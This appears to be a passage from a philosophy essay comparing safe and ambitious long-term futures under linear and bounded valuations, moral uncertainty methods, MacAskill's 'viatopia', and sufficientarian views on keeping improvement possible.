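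One can also defend the safe option without appealing to a threshold. The ambitious option raises the risk of extinction from 5% to 20% and adds a 10% risk of dystopia, and people alive today might bear those risks for benefits that go mostly to others. Someone who accepts the linear valuation could still think it wrong to impose these risks on them. She could object to the better prospect on that ground, as Turri's defence of satisficing allows, without claiming that Common-sense utopia is nearly as good as the best future.

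### When we don't know which valuation is right

If someone thinks the two valuations are equally likely to be correct and averages them, the safe option scores about 0.41 and the ambitious one 0.60. She should choose the safe option only if she is more than about 76% confident that Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8.

But this average again gives the difference between extinction and the best feasible future equal importance on both valuations. We can use each valuation to compare outcomes by its own standards, but neither determines how to convert its units into the other's.

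She could instead assume that Common-sense utopia is better than extinction by the same amount on both valuations. If that amount is 0.8 units, the best feasible future is worth 1 unit on the first valuation and 8,000 on the second. The safe option is then better by 0.17 units if the first valuation is right, while the ambitious option is better by about 4,400 units if the second is right. She would have to be more than 99.99% confident in the first valuation to choose the safe option.

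Moorhouse and MacAskill add a third view, on which good things have an upper limit but bad things don't, so that dystopia is worth −10,000. They give each view a probability of one third and compare several methods:

| What the views agree about | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| The difference between extinction and the best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 |
| How much outcomes typically vary in value | Slightly ahead | Close behind |
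| Whatever each pair of views seems to have in common | About 167 | About 1,667 |

The numbers in the last row come from comparing the views in pairs. The linear view and the third view both count suffering without limit, so dystopia should be worth −10,000 units on both. On the linear view, the best and worst futures are equally far from extinction in value, so the best is worth 10,000 units. The third view and the fully bounded one place the same limit on good things, so the best future is worth 1 unit on both.

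Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because its results depend on the size of the universe. The astronomical discoveries of the 1920s would have cut the linear view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been in choices whose effects stayed the same size. It would be strange for a view on which scale matters to lose influence because the universe turned out to be larger.

Methods that avoid this can have the opposite problem. MacAskill and Assadi consider a series of views on which the best use of resources is a thousand, a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary uses. Unless we are a hundred times less confident in each view than in the one before, which would be hard to justify, the average can grow without limit. The most extreme views would then determine the result, however little we believed them. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion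 about which option to choose, which seems wise when the answer depends so heavily on the method.

### Keeping improvement possible

The choice would be easier if we could secure Common-sense utopia now and still reach something better later. Suppose a third option has a 5% chance of extinction and a 95% chance of Common-sense utopia, whose inhabitants then have a probability q of reaching the best feasible future. If Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8, this option is worth 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2q). If Common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, the option is worth about 0.95q. When q is above about 63%, the third option beats both other options on either of the original valuations, so we don't need to decide how to compare them.

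MacAskill calls a similar aim "viatopia", a society well placed to reach a near-best future without having decided in advance what that future should be. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he lists ways to keep options open. Countries could postpone claims to resources in space and prevent anyone from using advanced AI to set up a permanent autocracy. They could also write expiry dates into major laws and institutions, so that each generation has to renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which permanent ones replaced about nine years later.

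MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined these proposals in depth and that many could turn out to be harmful. Some also conflict with each other. One way to slow down AI development is to give a single country a large enough lead that it can pause, but this increases the risk of concentrating too much power. Keeping options open can also preserve bad ones. If the inhabitants of the third option also had a 1% chance of ending up in dystopia, its value would fall by only about 0.02 if dystopia is worth −1, but by about 95 if dystopia is worth −10,000.

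Someone can support this position without being a sufficientarian. A utilitarian might want everyone to have enough because people who are hungry or afraid are less able to think about the long run. They might also want to keep options open because we may be wrong about what is valuable. An egalitarian or a prioritarian could agree for similar reasons.

Sufficientarian premises matter when the two aims conflict. Suppose we could raise q from 65% to 70% by leaving a million people at 40 for the rest of their lives. On a linear view, the five-point gain in the chance of the best feasible future would far outweigh those people's shortfalls. A sufficientarian who gives shortfalls lexical priority would refuse the trade, and so might one who thinks people alive now have a right to enough.

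The other half of the position is harder for some sufficientarians to accept. If gains above the threshold have no weight, the chance of a better future is not worth preserving for its own sake. Sufficientarians still have a reason not to make Common-sense utopia permanent, because they might have misjudged what counts as enough or who counts as a person. If its digital workers later turned out to have moral status and to be at 20, the other inhabitants would need to be able to change the arrangements.
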